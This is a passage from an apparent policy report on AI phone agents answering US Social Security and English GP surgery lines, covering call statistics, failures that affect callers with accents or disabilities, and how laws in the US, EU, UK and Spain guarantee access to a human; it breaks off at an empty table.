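The Indiana study also shows how an office could detect losses that don't appear in its call logs. The office could introduce the agent in a few randomly chosen counties and compare enrolment there with the rest. The pilot would have to run longer than one renewal period. Indiana expanded to 27 more counties after only five months, when many people in the original 12 had not yet reached their first renewal under the new system.

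## Do more people get through with an AI front door than without one?

AI agents probably help more callers get an answer on phone lines where staff couldn't keep up. Nobody has measured how many more callers get what they called for, and some people who could manage with a receptionist can't get past an agent. The best evidence comes from the US Social Security Administration's national phone line and from GP surgeries in South Yorkshire, England.

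### How good were the staffed lines?

Many callers were failing to get through long before AI agents arrived. Social Security's national line received 48.2 million calls between October 2023 and April 2024, and more than half ended without any service, according to figures the Social Security Administration (SSA) sent to Senator Collins. Staff take calls only from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays, so even without a queue, nobody can reach a person for about two-thirds of the week. The agency's old phone system could hold about 12,000 calls before it began turning people away, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's audit *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025). Some queues on the new system hold up to 40,000.

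GP surgeries had similar trouble, according to Healthwatch bodies, which collect patients' views of health services in England. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) reports that at one surgery, patients' top complaint in every survey was that they couldn't get through on the phone. An earlier survey of 227 people, Healthwatch Rotherham's *Accessing GP services in Rotherham*, found the same problem in a nearby town.

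Staffed lines also shut some people out. Healthwatch's *Barriers to accessing Primary Care Services for Rotherham residents* describes people who struggled to book appointments because English wasn't their first language. Emma, an AI receptionist used in the area, supports 17 languages, according to its developer, QuantumLoopAI. Healthwatch Doncaster considers this kind of feature the biggest opportunity it found, because the doctor could read what the patient said instead of what a relative passed on. But at one surgery, nobody knew of any patient who had used it.

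### Social Security's phone agent

Social Security introduced its AI phone agent in April 2025. By July, it was handling nearly 41% of calls, according to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*. The agency said call routing and voice automation handled 40% of calls in the year to September 2026 (*Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026).

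These percentages depend on which calls the agency includes. In the year to September 2025, automation handled 35 million calls, 37% of those received but about half of those served. The agency has claimed that 90% of the calls it handled went through self-service or "convenient callbacks". The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) objected that automation accounted for only 40.7%. The rest of the 90% were callers waiting for a person to ring them back.

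The agency's figures for the same seven months, two years apart, allow a rough comparison of service before and after the agent arrived.

| Calls, in millions | Oct 2023 to Apr 2024 | Oct 2025 to Apr 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National line: received | 48.2 | 48.3 | Almost none |
| National line: served by staff | 16.3 | 22.9 | +6.6 |
| National line: served by automation | 6.7 | 13.2 | +6.4 |
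| Local offices: served by staff | 14.7 | 11.8 | −2.9 |
| Local offices: served by automation | 0 | 5.7 | +5.7 |

On the national line, calls that ended without service fell from 25 million to 12 million. Staff account for about half of the improvement. But the agency had moved staff from local offices to the national line, and across both, automation accounts for 77% of the extra calls served. Even if automation had helped nobody, staff would still have served 3.6 million more calls than two years earlier.

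The growth in automation is less certain than the table suggests. The agency's figures imply about 960,000 automated calls a month in the earlier period, while the inspector general gives about 300,000 for that fiscal year. The winter between the two periods can't be used for comparison, because until April 2025 the agency counted each automated response as a separate call. The automated calls also include older self-service options, such as requesting a replacement Medicare card, so not all of them are conversations with AI.

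### What counts as a call served?

Social Security appears to count a call as served by automation if the caller chose an option or completed a task and the call didn't go on to staff. Someone who asked one question, got an irrelevant answer and hung up would therefore count as served. The figure is close to a containment rate, the share of calls that end without reaching staff.

John McGing, a former Social Security employee, called with a question about preventing overpayments to his son. The agent kept giving him stock answers and ignored his key presses, then eventually malfunctioned and put him through to a person. His call was therefore probably counted as one that staff served. If he had given up before then, the call might have counted as a success for automation.

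AARP, which represents older Americans, called the Social Security phone line about 25 times for *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. On some calls, the AI agent couldn't answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. A lawyer at a legal aid group in Philadelphia told AARP that the agent had hung up on some clients after treating their questions as answered. She also said the agent had improved dramatically since its launch. AARP called its test unscientific, and 25 calls are too few to estimate a failure rate.

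The agency could measure this itself, but it sends its post-call survey only to people who spoke to staff. Of those who responded in fiscal 2025, 87% said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. People who dealt only with automation have to find a feedback form on the website, and those who called because they couldn't use the website are unlikely to do that. The agency does review transcripts of automated calls. A spokesperson told AARP that automation lets staff concentrate on more complex needs.

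### How long did people wait?

The wait that Social Security publishes is the average speed of answer, which counts a wait of zero for anyone who accepts a callback as soon as the agency offers one. The inspector general also obtained the actual waits for fiscal 2025.

| Average wait, in minutes | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published speed of answer | 13 | 30 | 7 |
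| People who stayed on hold | 51 | 100 | 19 |
| People who got a callback | 109 | 152 | 62 |

Staff served 9.3 million people who held and 23.8 million who took callbacks. Over the year, those who held waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), and those who took callbacks waited 108.6 minutes. Combining the two gives:

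(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 108.6) ÷ 33.1 ≈ 95 minutes

The published average for the year was about 16 minutes. Waiting for a callback is easier than staying on hold because people can get on with their day, but they still go without help in the meantime. The callback may never come, because the agency cancels any requests left at the end of the day. These averages also exclude about 25 million calls that year in which the caller gave up or heard a busy message.

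The only independent measurement is much smaller. In June 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff made 51 calls over six days and waited on hold for a person. According to the Social Security War Room, a group of Senate Democrats that she leads, 19 of the calls reached someone, after an average wait of 102 minutes. The line cut off another 23, and the staff gave up on the remaining nine. The inspector general's average for callers who stayed on hold that month was 64.5 minutes, so the survey may have overstated the typical wait. Both figures are still several times the published 13.3 minutes.

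The Social Security War Room's *Saving Social Security*, published in April 2026, says the true wait was "over ten times higher" than the agency claimed. It cites the June 2025 survey, which put the difference at 8.5 times, and contains no newer measurement, so it doesn't show how long people waited in 2026.

The Social Security Administration (2025) responded to critics by correctly pointing out that the audit had found its published figures accurate and its service improved. Commissioner Frank Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency had changed what it published to avoid discouraging people from calling. But someone with a half-hour lunch break needs to know if the wait is two hours before deciding whether to call.

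Waits have probably fallen a great deal since then. The Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes for July 2026 and 5.6 minutes for the whole fiscal year. In 2025, about 72% of the people staff served had taken callbacks. If that share held in July 2026, the others would have waited about two minutes on hold. Hold and callback times would show whether waits have fallen, but the agency had not resumed publishing them by March 2026, according to *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, a report by the left-leaning Center on Budget and Policy Priorities.

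### Was it the AI or the extra staff?

Too much changed at the agency at once for anyone to separate the effects. Its workforce fell by about 7,500, or 13%, in the year to January 2026, and nearly 1,300 of those who left were contact representatives, who help callers and visitors. The national line had about 4,670 staff available in October 2024 and 4,050 the following June. In July, the agency began assigning about 1,000 local office staff to the line each day.

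The published wait fell from 19.7 minutes in March 2025 to 11.6 in May, as the AI agent arrived. Over the same period, the number of callers served also fell, from 7.7 million to 5.1 million, as a surge caused by a new benefits law eased. The wait then fell from 13.3 minutes in June to 7.5 in July, when the extra staff arrived. This drop is easier to attribute to the extra staff, because the line served slightly more people in July than in June.

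News reports cited by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities describe further transfers of 500 staff in December and 800 in January. Some transferred staff reportedly got three hours of training instead of the promised eight before taking calls, according to a March 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren and other senators. Callers are worse off if they get an answer sooner but from someone who can't help them.

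It is less clear whether other services suffered. The number of disability appeals awaiting a hearing rose 24% in a year, which the Center partly blames on staff losses. But the agency reports that average waits at local offices fell from 30 to 21 minutes over two years and that fewer new disability claims were pending.

In the summer of 2025, the agency had a fault that these waiting times would not reveal. To shorten queues, it had begun sending calls for one local office to staff at others. Employees told NPR that they could often see the caller's case but couldn't act on it, because it belonged to another office. The agency denied this. NPR's *Social Security announces a phone service fix* (2025) reports that two days after NPR's first story, the agency conceded that staff had been unable to fully help "a very small percentage of customers" and announced a fix. NPR's account doesn't suggest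 that AI chose the wrong office, but an AI agent that routes calls could easily cause the same hidden fault, in which people reach someone quickly and then have to start again.

### Emma in South Yorkshire

Emma, an AI receptionist, picks up a surgery's phone at once, asks why the patient is calling, takes their details and asks some questions. It then sends the surgery a written request, which a member of staff reads before deciding what to do. Patients don't have to queue on the phone, but their requests may still wait in an inbox. Doctors at a practice in North Lincolnshire said staff contacted most patients within hours, although some patients reported mistakes with their dates of birth, according to Digital Watch's *AI receptionist begins work at UK GP surgery*.

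Healthwatch Doncaster spent six months asking patients, receptionists and practice managers across South Yorkshire about Emma and similar systems. It doesn't say how many people it heard from, and it warns that people mostly get in touch when something has gone wrong. Its report is therefore good evidence of the kinds of problems patients have, but not of how common they are.

Results differed sharply between surgeries. The surgery that had constant complaints about its phones still uses its system, and Healthwatch Doncaster says it is going well. A Barnsley surgery has used one longer than any other Healthwatch found. Staff morale there collapsed at first and the manager wanted to stop, but after six months she said she would do it again. A Sheffield surgery turned its system off.

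Another surgery brought in Emma because it couldn't recruit or keep receptionists. Patients who couldn't use Emma queued outside before eight in the morning and took the same-day appointments while others were still answering its questions on the phone. Patients accused one another of queue jumping and took their anger out on the receptionists. The surgery then stopped same-day booking at the desk, the only way of booking that had worked for people who couldn't manage the phone. It has since turned Emma off but still can't keep its staff.

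Healthwatch Doncaster attributes most of the difference to how surgeries ran their systems. Where things went well, someone read what the system produced, reported its mistakes and checked the corrections. That work is close to a full-time job. Two surgeries that commented on the cost had not cut any reception posts. The manager of one said its system cost as much as a full-time employee and that she would have preferred the employee. The other told patients that its system cost more than a receptionist.

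An extra receptionist would not have matched the agent's speed at eight in the morning. If 90 patients ring at once, even three receptionists spending four minutes on each call would need two hours to answer them all. The surgeries also said they couldn't find receptionists to hire.

### Who couldn't get through to Emma?

Trouble with Yorkshire accents was the most common complaint. One patient rang four times without the system understanding her answers and nearly gave up. When the system can't make out a word, it may ask the patient to spell it, sometimes with the phonetic alphabet ("M for Mike"). That is a sensible precaution for the name of a medicine, but few patients know the phonetic alphabet or can spell their own medication. These requests also mostly affect people with strong accents or names that are uncommon in English.

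Older patients told Healthwatch that they couldn't understand what they were supposed to do and feared the system would cut them off if they said the wrong thing. People without a smartphone or internet access can't use a system that replies by sending a link. Suppliers said that patients who explain this at the start of the call are automatically put through to a person only if the surgery has chosen that setting, but most surgeries had never checked whether they had.

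A woman recovering from a stroke had fragmented speech and needed speakerphone because she could hold the handset with only one hand, but Emma asked her not to use it. After several failed attempts to book, she moved to another practice. Her old practice later withdrew the system, according to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*, which reports findings by Healthwatch Rotherham. Another patient told Healthwatch Rotherham they had hung up and not bothered trying to book. Others went to the practice in person.

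QuantumLoopAI replied that it trains Emma on many accents and dialects, that callers can always ask for a person, and that over 90% of patients say the service has improved. The Next Web doesn't say how many patients the company asked, or whether they included people who had hung up. Emma may not transfer a patient to staff at the first request, since each surgery decides how many times the patient has to ask.

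The 90% figure and the complaints could both be accurate. Many patients, especially younger ones, told Healthwatch Doncaster that they preferred the new system because they could state their request and get on with their day. At a practice with 10,000 patients, 90% satisfaction would still leave up to 1,000 who had seen no improvement, and some of them might have lost their only way of contacting the practice.

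As a partial remedy, surgeries can already keep a list of phone numbers whose calls always go straight to a person. Practice managers described it as one of their most valuable tools, but hardly any patients know it exists. Some vulnerable people were on the list without anyone having told them or their families, and some surgeries only accept requests to join it by email or online form.

The list takes little staff time to run. If a surgery gets 300 calls a day, one in ten comes from a listed number, and each of those takes four minutes, staff spend two hours a day on them. But the system recognises callers by phone number, so the list won't help someone who rings from a borrowed phone, or a patient who had a stroke last week and may not be on the list yet. Those patients need the system to transfer them to staff the first time it fails to understand them.

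### Working for most people and never for some

Suppose an agent fails on 10% of first calls, and everyone it fails tries again, up to three calls in all. If the failures are random, like a bad line, almost everyone gets through in the end:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 person left without help

If instead the agent fails to understand the same 100 people every time, all 100 are still without help after three calls. The agent is unavailable to them all year, although it succeeds on 90% of first calls in both cases. The Department for Work and Pensions' 97% success rate for speech recognition could likewise mean that everyone has an occasional failed call or that a few people's calls always fail.

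An operator can check whether failures are random by linking repeat calls from the same number. If they are random, 90% of second calls should succeed. If far fewer do, the agent is probably failing the same people repeatedly. The operator should also count people who never call back.

Small differences in recognition can become large ones over a whole call. Suppose the agent needs five details from a patient, such as her name, date of birth and postcode, and gets each right 98% of the time. It will get all five right on 90% of calls. If it gets each detail right only 80% of the time for another patient, that falls to 33%. Letting patients correct a detail would help both, but the second patient would have to make far more corrections.

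Testing by accent alone would miss many of the people affected. The racial gap in speech recognition that Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020 may have narrowed as the technology improved, but accurate recognition isn't always enough. For *In the last year, it's gotten a lot worse*, Savin, Freitag and Borus interviewed 52 specialists who help people claim US disability benefits. The specialists said Social Security's 2025 changes, including its AI phone system, fell hardest on groups such as people with communication, cognitive or psychiatric disabilities. Some clients of the Philadelphia legal aid group don't know what to ask, and need a trained person to help them explain.

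The interviews took place between July and September 2025, soon after the agent's launch and during the staff cuts, so they don't separate the agent's effect from that of the cuts or show how the agent works today. They also covered only people with a representative. Savin and colleagues expect that claimants without one have a harder time, and recommend letting callers bypass the agent.

A human receptionist can also struggle with an accent or impaired speech, and a deaf patient may be unable to use either kind of phone line. But a receptionist can notice that someone is crying, or recognise a regular patient's voice. If one receptionist can't understand a patient, another might, but a single agent used by hundreds of surgeries could fail her at every one of them.

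### How to find out

The best test would compare the same service before and after it adopts an agent, measuring successful access (the share of people seeking help who got what they needed in time). Twenty surgeries that planned to buy an agent could introduce it in random order over a year. Results from the surgeries still waiting would show what happens without the agent, including any effect of winter illness or a new booking rule. Each surgery should record its staffing so that researchers don't attribute the effect of an extra receptionist to the agent.

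The count has to cover every route into the surgery. In South Yorkshire, phone calls fell at some surgeries while the front desk got busier, so comparing phone calls alone would have made the agent look better than it was. The study should count each person seeking help once, however many times they try by phone, online or in person. Healthwatch Doncaster found that almost nobody was counting people who hung up or left the practice, so the study should follow them up too.

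If successful access rose from 78% to 83%, researchers would need to follow up about 1,000 people from each period to have a good chance of detecting the change. They would also need to interview extra people with strong accents, impaired speech or no internet access, because a random sample would include too few of them.

Social Security runs a national line, so it can't stagger use of the agent by location. Sending a random tenth of callers straight to staff would understate the difference the agent makes, because those callers would also benefit from the shorter queue it creates by handling other people's calls. The agency could switch the agent off on randomly chosen quiet days and compare everyone who rang on those days with everyone who rang on similar days with the agent on. In the meantime, it could each month phone a few hundred people whose calls automation had "served" and ask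 whether they had got what they needed.

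## What access do existing laws guarantee?

Existing laws protect bank customers from AI agent outages better than they protect patients, benefit claimants or people in crisis. Banks in the EU and UK must plan to keep important services running when a supplier fails. New rights to speak to a human mainly cover paying customers. Rules for health and emergency services mostly cover records and phone networks. Benefits offices have legal deadlines, but claimants who can't reach the office may still lose their benefits.

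### Rights to reach a person

From 1 January 2027, Californians will have a right to speak to a person, as Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) reports. The law applies to large private businesses, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). Spain's Law 10/2025 covers more organisations and requires a much shorter wait, according to the consolidated text in the country's official gazette, BOE (2025).

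| | California | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Suppliers of basic services such as energy, water and transport; other companies above a size threshold; central government |
| Wait for a person | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Under three minutes for 95% of requests |
| Penalty | Up to $5,000, then up to $10,000 for each later violation | Fines under Spain's consumer code, up to €100,000 for a serious breach |
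| Status in December 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | In force, with time to adapt until 28 December 2026 |

The Spanish law's size threshold is 250 workers, €50 million in turnover or a €43 million balance sheet. Banks and phone companies follow their own sectors' rules first. The law's preamble mentions six months to adapt, but *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención* (Salvador, 2026) gives one year.

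Neither law does much to guarantee access to the services that matter most in this report. California's law covers only private businesses, so it doesn't apply to a benefits office. It also exempts hospitals' communications about care, including appointment scheduling. A chain of clinics without a hospital licence could be covered, but only if its revenue exceeds $500 million. A free crisis line isn't covered because the law applies only to services that customers pay for or are expected to pay for.

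Spain's law covers large private clinic groups because of their size, but not small practices. It names only central government, while regional governments run most public health care. It applies to services that people pay for, so someone claiming a state benefit probably can't rely on it. Small non-profits that supply basic services have lighter requirements, but a charity's free helpline doesn't count as a basic service.

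Catalonia has gone further by banning compulsory appointments at public offices, in a law published on 8 December 2025 (BOE, 2025). A claimant whose call fails can therefore go to the office without booking first.

California's law has a large exception for outages. A company doesn't violate the law if an "information technology or telecommunications" outage prevents it from complying. If its AI agent fails and that also disables the transfer to staff, the company can argue that the exception covers both failures. A prosecutor could reply that the company couldn't comply because it had no backup, but the law's text doesn't require one.

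The law also requires only a good-faith effort, and a company can meet that requirement by adopting "commercially reasonable" standards. Customers can't sue under the law, so they depend on a public prosecutor to enforce it. The law doesn't define whether each caller counts as a separate violation. For an outage affecting 1,000 callers, the maximum penalty would be just under $10 million if each caller counted separately, but $5,000 if the whole outage counted as one violation.

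The law became weaker as it went through the legislature. An early draft required a person within five minutes and a complaints process for people who couldn't reach one, according to the versions in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). The final law allows 15 minutes, offers the appointment as an alternative and has no complaints process.

Spain's law deals better with an agent that answers but doesn't help. A call counts as effectively answered only if the customer can explain why she is calling and ask for a person. She can ask at any point, and the company can't end the call because the wait is too long. The company also has to prove that it complied, so the customer doesn't have to produce phone records she doesn't have.

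The 95% target still allows long outages, because companies evaluate their performance once a year. Suppose a company takes calls on 250 days a year and receives the same number each day. It could miss every request for a person on 12 of those days and still meet the target if it answered all the others in time.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that count. The list includes AI that a public authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses to evaluate whether people qualify for public benefits and services, including health care. It also includes AI that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending help or triages emergency patients.

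Many AI agents that handle people's first contact with a service would fall outside those categories. An agent that interviews claimants and assesses their eligibility is on the list, but one that only books the interviews probably isn't. Most of Indiana's failures came before the assessment, in calls and paperwork. A clinic's booking agent that listens for urgent symptoms is a harder case, because a regulator would have to decide whether that amounts to emergency triage.

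Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Their developers must make them "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for example with backups. The article sets no minimum availability and no maximum length for an outage.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers organisations that use high-risk AI systems. A benefits office would have to follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the office has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and tell the developer and the authorities. The article doesn't require the office to have another way of serving claimants in the meantime, so an office with no staffed phone line could comply by switching off a dangerous agent, even if callers then couldn't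 get help.

Companies that break these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined. The Act applies to developers that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

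None of this yet applies to the uses in Annex III. The rules were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which the Official Journal of the European Union published on 24 July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The delay is partly because the standards bodies missed their deadlines for the technical standards that would help developers comply. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

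The EU's NIS2 Directive requires many medium-sized and large health care providers to plan for business continuity, including backups and disaster recovery. It deals with the security of networks and information systems, so it would cover an AI agent as one system among many. It doesn't limit how long a patient can wait to get through.

### American rules on phone lines and health records

US regulators have written detailed rules on keeping emergency calls and health data available, but most of the organisations that must comply do not operate the AI agent themselves.

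| Rule | Who must comply | What they must do | How regulators enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 911 reliability (adopted in 2013) | Companies that route 911 calls or deliver them to dispatch centres | Certify each year that they have taken reasonable steps on separate circuits, backup power and network monitoring | Fines from the FCC |
| 988 outage reports (adopted in 2023) | Phone companies and the companies that route 988 calls | Report large outages of 30 minutes or more that could affect the crisis line | Fines from the FCC |
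| Contingency plans for health data (in force since 2005) | Health insurers, most clinics and hospitals, and suppliers that handle patient data for them | Back up data, plan how to restore it and plan how to keep critical processes going in an emergency | Fines of up to about $2 million a year for repeated breaches of one provision |

The 911 rule addresses single points of failure by requiring a company to check whether the circuits that carry 911 calls to a dispatch centre share any physical route, so that one severed cable can't stop them all. But the rule covers only the network that brings calls to the centre, not the centre itself. San Diego County's AI agent answers a non-emergency number, so the rule doesn't cover it either.

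The health data rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, defines availability as data being accessible and usable on demand by an authorised person. This doesn't guarantee that patients can get help. If a clinic's phone agent fails while its records stay accessible to staff, the data is fully available even though no patient can book an appointment. An agent company that handles patient data for the clinic must also have a contingency plan, but the plan only has to protect the data and the processes that keep it secure, so the company could comply without providing a second way to answer the phone.

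The rule requires a clinic to have a plan for emergencies as well as copies of its files. Regulators also expect the clinic to consider testing the plan and ranking its software by importance. A clinic that did this carefully would probably include its phone agent in the ranking, but a small clinic with little time might reasonably read the rule as being about records and plan only for those.

### What banks have to do

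Since 31 March 2022, the UK's operational resilience rules have required banks, insurers, payment companies and some other large financial firms to identify their important business services, which are those whose loss could cause customers intolerable harm or threaten the financial system. For each service, the firm must set an impact tolerance, which is the longest disruption it can allow before the harm becomes intolerable.

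Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to take calls from customers whose cards have been stolen.

1. **Name the service.** The service is blocking a stolen card. The AI agent is only one way to deliver it.
2. **Set the limit.** The bank looks at how quickly thieves spend money, how many customers would be affected and how many of them are vulnerable. It decides that nobody should have to wait more than two hours.
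3. **Map what the service needs.** This includes the phone carrier, the agent, the language model's supplier, the card database and the staff.
4. **Test it.** The bank imagines a severe but plausible failure, such as losing the agent at 5 p.m. on the last Friday before Christmas.
5. **Fix what fails.** The board approves a written assessment of the weaknesses and the plan to remove them.

Suppose 200 customers an hour report stolen cards that evening and the staff can take 60 calls an hour. By 6 p.m., 140 people are waiting, and the last of them won't reach anyone for another two hours and 20 minutes. The bank fails its test within the first hour. If it adds a keypad menu on a separate system that can block 150 cards an hour, only 50 callers an hour need staff, and no queue builds up.

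The test assumes that the agent has failed, so the bank can't pass by arguing that a failure is unlikely. This makes an impact tolerance different from an availability target. A service that fails once a year for eight hours has 99.9% availability but breaks a two-hour tolerance. A service that fails for an hour every week stays within that tolerance, even though its availability is only 99.4%. A regulator that wanted to protect the customers of both services would need both measures.

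Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances. The regulators can fine firms that can't, with no fixed maximum. Under older rules, they fined TSB, a British bank, £48.65 million in 2022 because a botched computer migration in 2018 had locked many customers out of their accounts.

The main weakness is that each firm sets its own tolerance. A bank that would struggle to meet a two-hour limit has a reason to conclude that customers can bear six hours of disruption. Regulators can challenge the figure, but customers generally can't, because firms don't have to publish it.

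The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most financial firms since 17 January 2025. A bank must keep a register of its contracts for digital services, consider whether it relies too heavily on one supplier, and have an exit plan for any supplier that supports a critical function. It must also test its continuity plans at least once a year. It must notify its regulator of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. National regulators set and impose the penalties.

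If the AI agent that customers use to reach a bank's services supports a critical function, these duties also cover the language model behind the agent. The bank would have to know who supplies the model and how it would manage without that supplier. A clinic that rents an agent built on the same model has no similar duty and may not know which model it is using.

Both systems also let regulators supervise the suppliers directly. Under DORA, EU regulators named 19 critical suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. None of the 19 mainly develops language models. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an inspection can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

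The UK's version took effect on 1 January 2025. A company has to comply only after the Treasury designates it as a critical third party, and a parliamentary committee complained in January 2026 that the Treasury hadn't yet designated any. If a designated supplier breaks the rules, regulators can publicly censure it or bar it from serving financial firms. A ban is hard to use against a supplier that many firms depend on, because it would cause the disruption the rules are meant to prevent.

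Clinics and benefits offices may gain a little from financial regulation of cloud companies, because they use some of the same suppliers. But a supplier could satisfy a financial regulator by giving banks priority when capacity is short, which would leave its other customers worse off.

### Deadlines for benefits

US law limits how long a state can take to decide an application for benefits. For SNAP food benefits, the limit is 30 days, or seven for households with almost no income or savings. For Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, it is 45 days, or 90 if the person applies on the basis of disability.

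These deadlines matter to someone who can't get through because they keep running while the phone line is down. A SNAP application needs only a name, an address and a signature to start the 30-day period. If a claimant submits these on the day the AI agent fails, her benefits will normally be backdated to that day.

Medicaid comes closest to requiring a fallback route. States must accept applications online, by phone, by post and in person, and people can return renewal forms in the same ways. A state that moved everything to an AI phone agent would break this rule even if the agent never failed. The Medicaid deadline has an exception for an "administrative or other emergency" beyond the agency's control, and a state might argue that its AI supplier's outage was one.

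The deadlines protect claimants less well when the office needs something from them. If a SNAP applicant hasn't had her interview by the 30th day, the state can deny her application and still count as having met the deadline. The office must tell her that she missed the interview, but she may then have to call to reschedule, and if nobody answers, the office's failure is recorded as hers.

In *Holmes v. Knodell*, Mary Holmes and other Missouri residents sued the state in February 2022 because they couldn't get through to its call centre for interviews and then lost or were refused food benefits. In May 2024 a federal judge, Douglas Harpool, ruled that Missouri had broken both the law on food benefits and the Americans with Disabilities Act. He treated the unreachable phone line as a legal failure by the state rather than a missed appointment by the applicant. The same reasoning should apply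 if a line is unreachable because an AI agent has stopped working.

The case also took more than two years to reach that ruling, while a household without food money needs help within days. The callers in Missouri faced long waits over many months, so their lawyers could show a pattern. A single day's outage would be much harder to bring to court.

Such lawsuits have since become riskier. In *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025), the US Supreme Court ruled that patients couldn't use a general civil rights statute to enforce one part of the Medicaid law. Plaintiffs have long used the same statute to enforce benefit deadlines. The ruling didn't decide whether they still can, but it gave states a stronger argument that they can't. The federal government can withhold money from a state that misses its deadlines, but that doesn't directly help the people who were waiting.

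More people will soon have to reach these offices. Under a 2025 law, states must check the eligibility of most adults in Medicaid's expansion group every six months instead of every 12, starting with renewals due on or after 31 December 2026.

### Disability law

Disability law offers the best protection for people whose requests an AI agent can't interpret even when it is working. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers state and local government, as well as most private clinics and charities that serve the public. Its regulations require automated phone systems that receive and direct calls to provide effective, real-time communication with people who use text telephones or relay services. The rule is older than today's AI agents, but they clearly do the same job as those phone systems.

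The regulations require organisations to keep accessible equipment in working order, but they allow "isolated or temporary interruptions" for maintenance or repairs. A one-day outage would probably fall within that exception, but weekly outages or a fault that cut off relay calls for a month probably wouldn't.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires organisations that serve the public to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people and to consider their needs in advance. It seems to be meant for patients like the woman in Rotherham whose speech had become fragmented after a stroke. A surgery would find it hard to argue that adding her number to its list of callers who go straight to staff is unreasonable.

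She would have to enforce the right herself, usually by suing in the county court within six months. In the US, someone who sues a private clinic under the Americans with Disabilities Act can get an order to fix the problem but no damages. The law grants strong rights but relies on people who are often ill, tired or short of money to enforce them, and few will go to court over a booking line when they can change doctors, as she did.

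### The English GP contract

GP practices in England must follow one of the few rules that guarantee access to a health service through a particular route. Since 1 October 2025, their NHS contract has required them to keep online request forms open from 8 a.m. to 6.30 p.m. on weekdays. Patients can use the forms for non-urgent appointments, questions about medication and administrative requests. Local NHS bodies enforce these terms and can issue a breach notice, withhold payments or, in the worst cases, end the contract.

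A separate change in 2023 stopped practices from telling patients to call back another day. At first contact, the practice must assess the patient's needs or direct them to a suitable service. A recorded message saying "our system is down, please try tomorrow" would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

Healthwatch Surrey's *Bridging the digital divide* gives an early idea of how the online rule is working. It draws on conversations with 90 residents in summer 2025 and early 2026. Practices were now keeping their forms open during normal hours, but nearly a quarter of respondents said the forms weren't always available when they expected. This doesn't prove that practices were breaking the rule, because many people wanted the forms open all night and some of the conversations took place before the rule took effect.

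The contract now requires every practice to have an online form, which patients can use when a phone agent fails, unless the same fault stops both. The form doesn't help the roughly one in ten people in the Surrey survey who said they lacked the skills or knowledge to use online services. They would have to go to the surgery in person.

### One day without the agent

Suppose an AI agent stops working at eight on a Monday morning and comes back on Tuesday.

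If a clinic's phone line fails in England, patients can still fill in the online form or go to the desk, and the practice has to respond. A practice that doesn't respond breaches its contract, but the patients get no compensation and the local NHS body may never hear about it. In California, a typical clinic is too small to be covered by the new law, and a chain big enough to be covered could claim the exception for outages. The clinic's contingency plan for health data might not apply, because the records are still working. A patient harmed by the delay could sue for negligence, but she would have to show that the clinic had a duty to provide a working phone line and that answering her call would have changed the outcome.

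If a benefits office's AI agent fails on a Monday that is the last day of the month, a new SNAP applicant loses little as long as she can get a form to the office another way, because the state still has to decide within 30 days. Someone whose renewal interview was due that day is much worse off, because no general rule gives her an extra day when the agent fails. She can appeal, within 90 days for SNAP, but she would need to show that she had called. If the agent answered and wrongly told her that her renewal was complete, the office's log may support the office. In the EU, the AI Act will eventually require benefits offices to keep logs if their agents assess eligibility, which could help a claimant if she is allowed to see them.

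Callers to crisis lines have the least protection. A charity that runs a free line is outside California's law and, in practice, Spain's. It may also be outside the US health data rules if it doesn't bill insurers. The 988 outage rule applies to phone companies, which have no outage to report when an AI agent answers a call but doesn't speak.

The agent could disable an existing safeguard. When a local 988 centre doesn't pick up, the network passes the call to another centre. If a centre used an AI agent that answered every call and then stopped responding, the network would treat those calls as answered and would not pass them on. No law described here would require anyone to find out that those people had called.

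## What access guarantees should regulators require?

Regulators have at least seven ways to protect people who depend on an AI agent to reach a service. For most callers, the best protection is a staffed route that still works when the agent is switched off. Benefit claimants also need automatic deadline extensions after an outage. A minimum uptime is the simplest requirement to write, but an operator can meet it while many callers get no help.

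The table states each requirement as a rule an inspector could check. Six resemble measures already proposed or adopted, but the wording and numbers here are illustrative.

| Requirement | Rule an inspector could check | Who has backed something similar |
|---|---|---|
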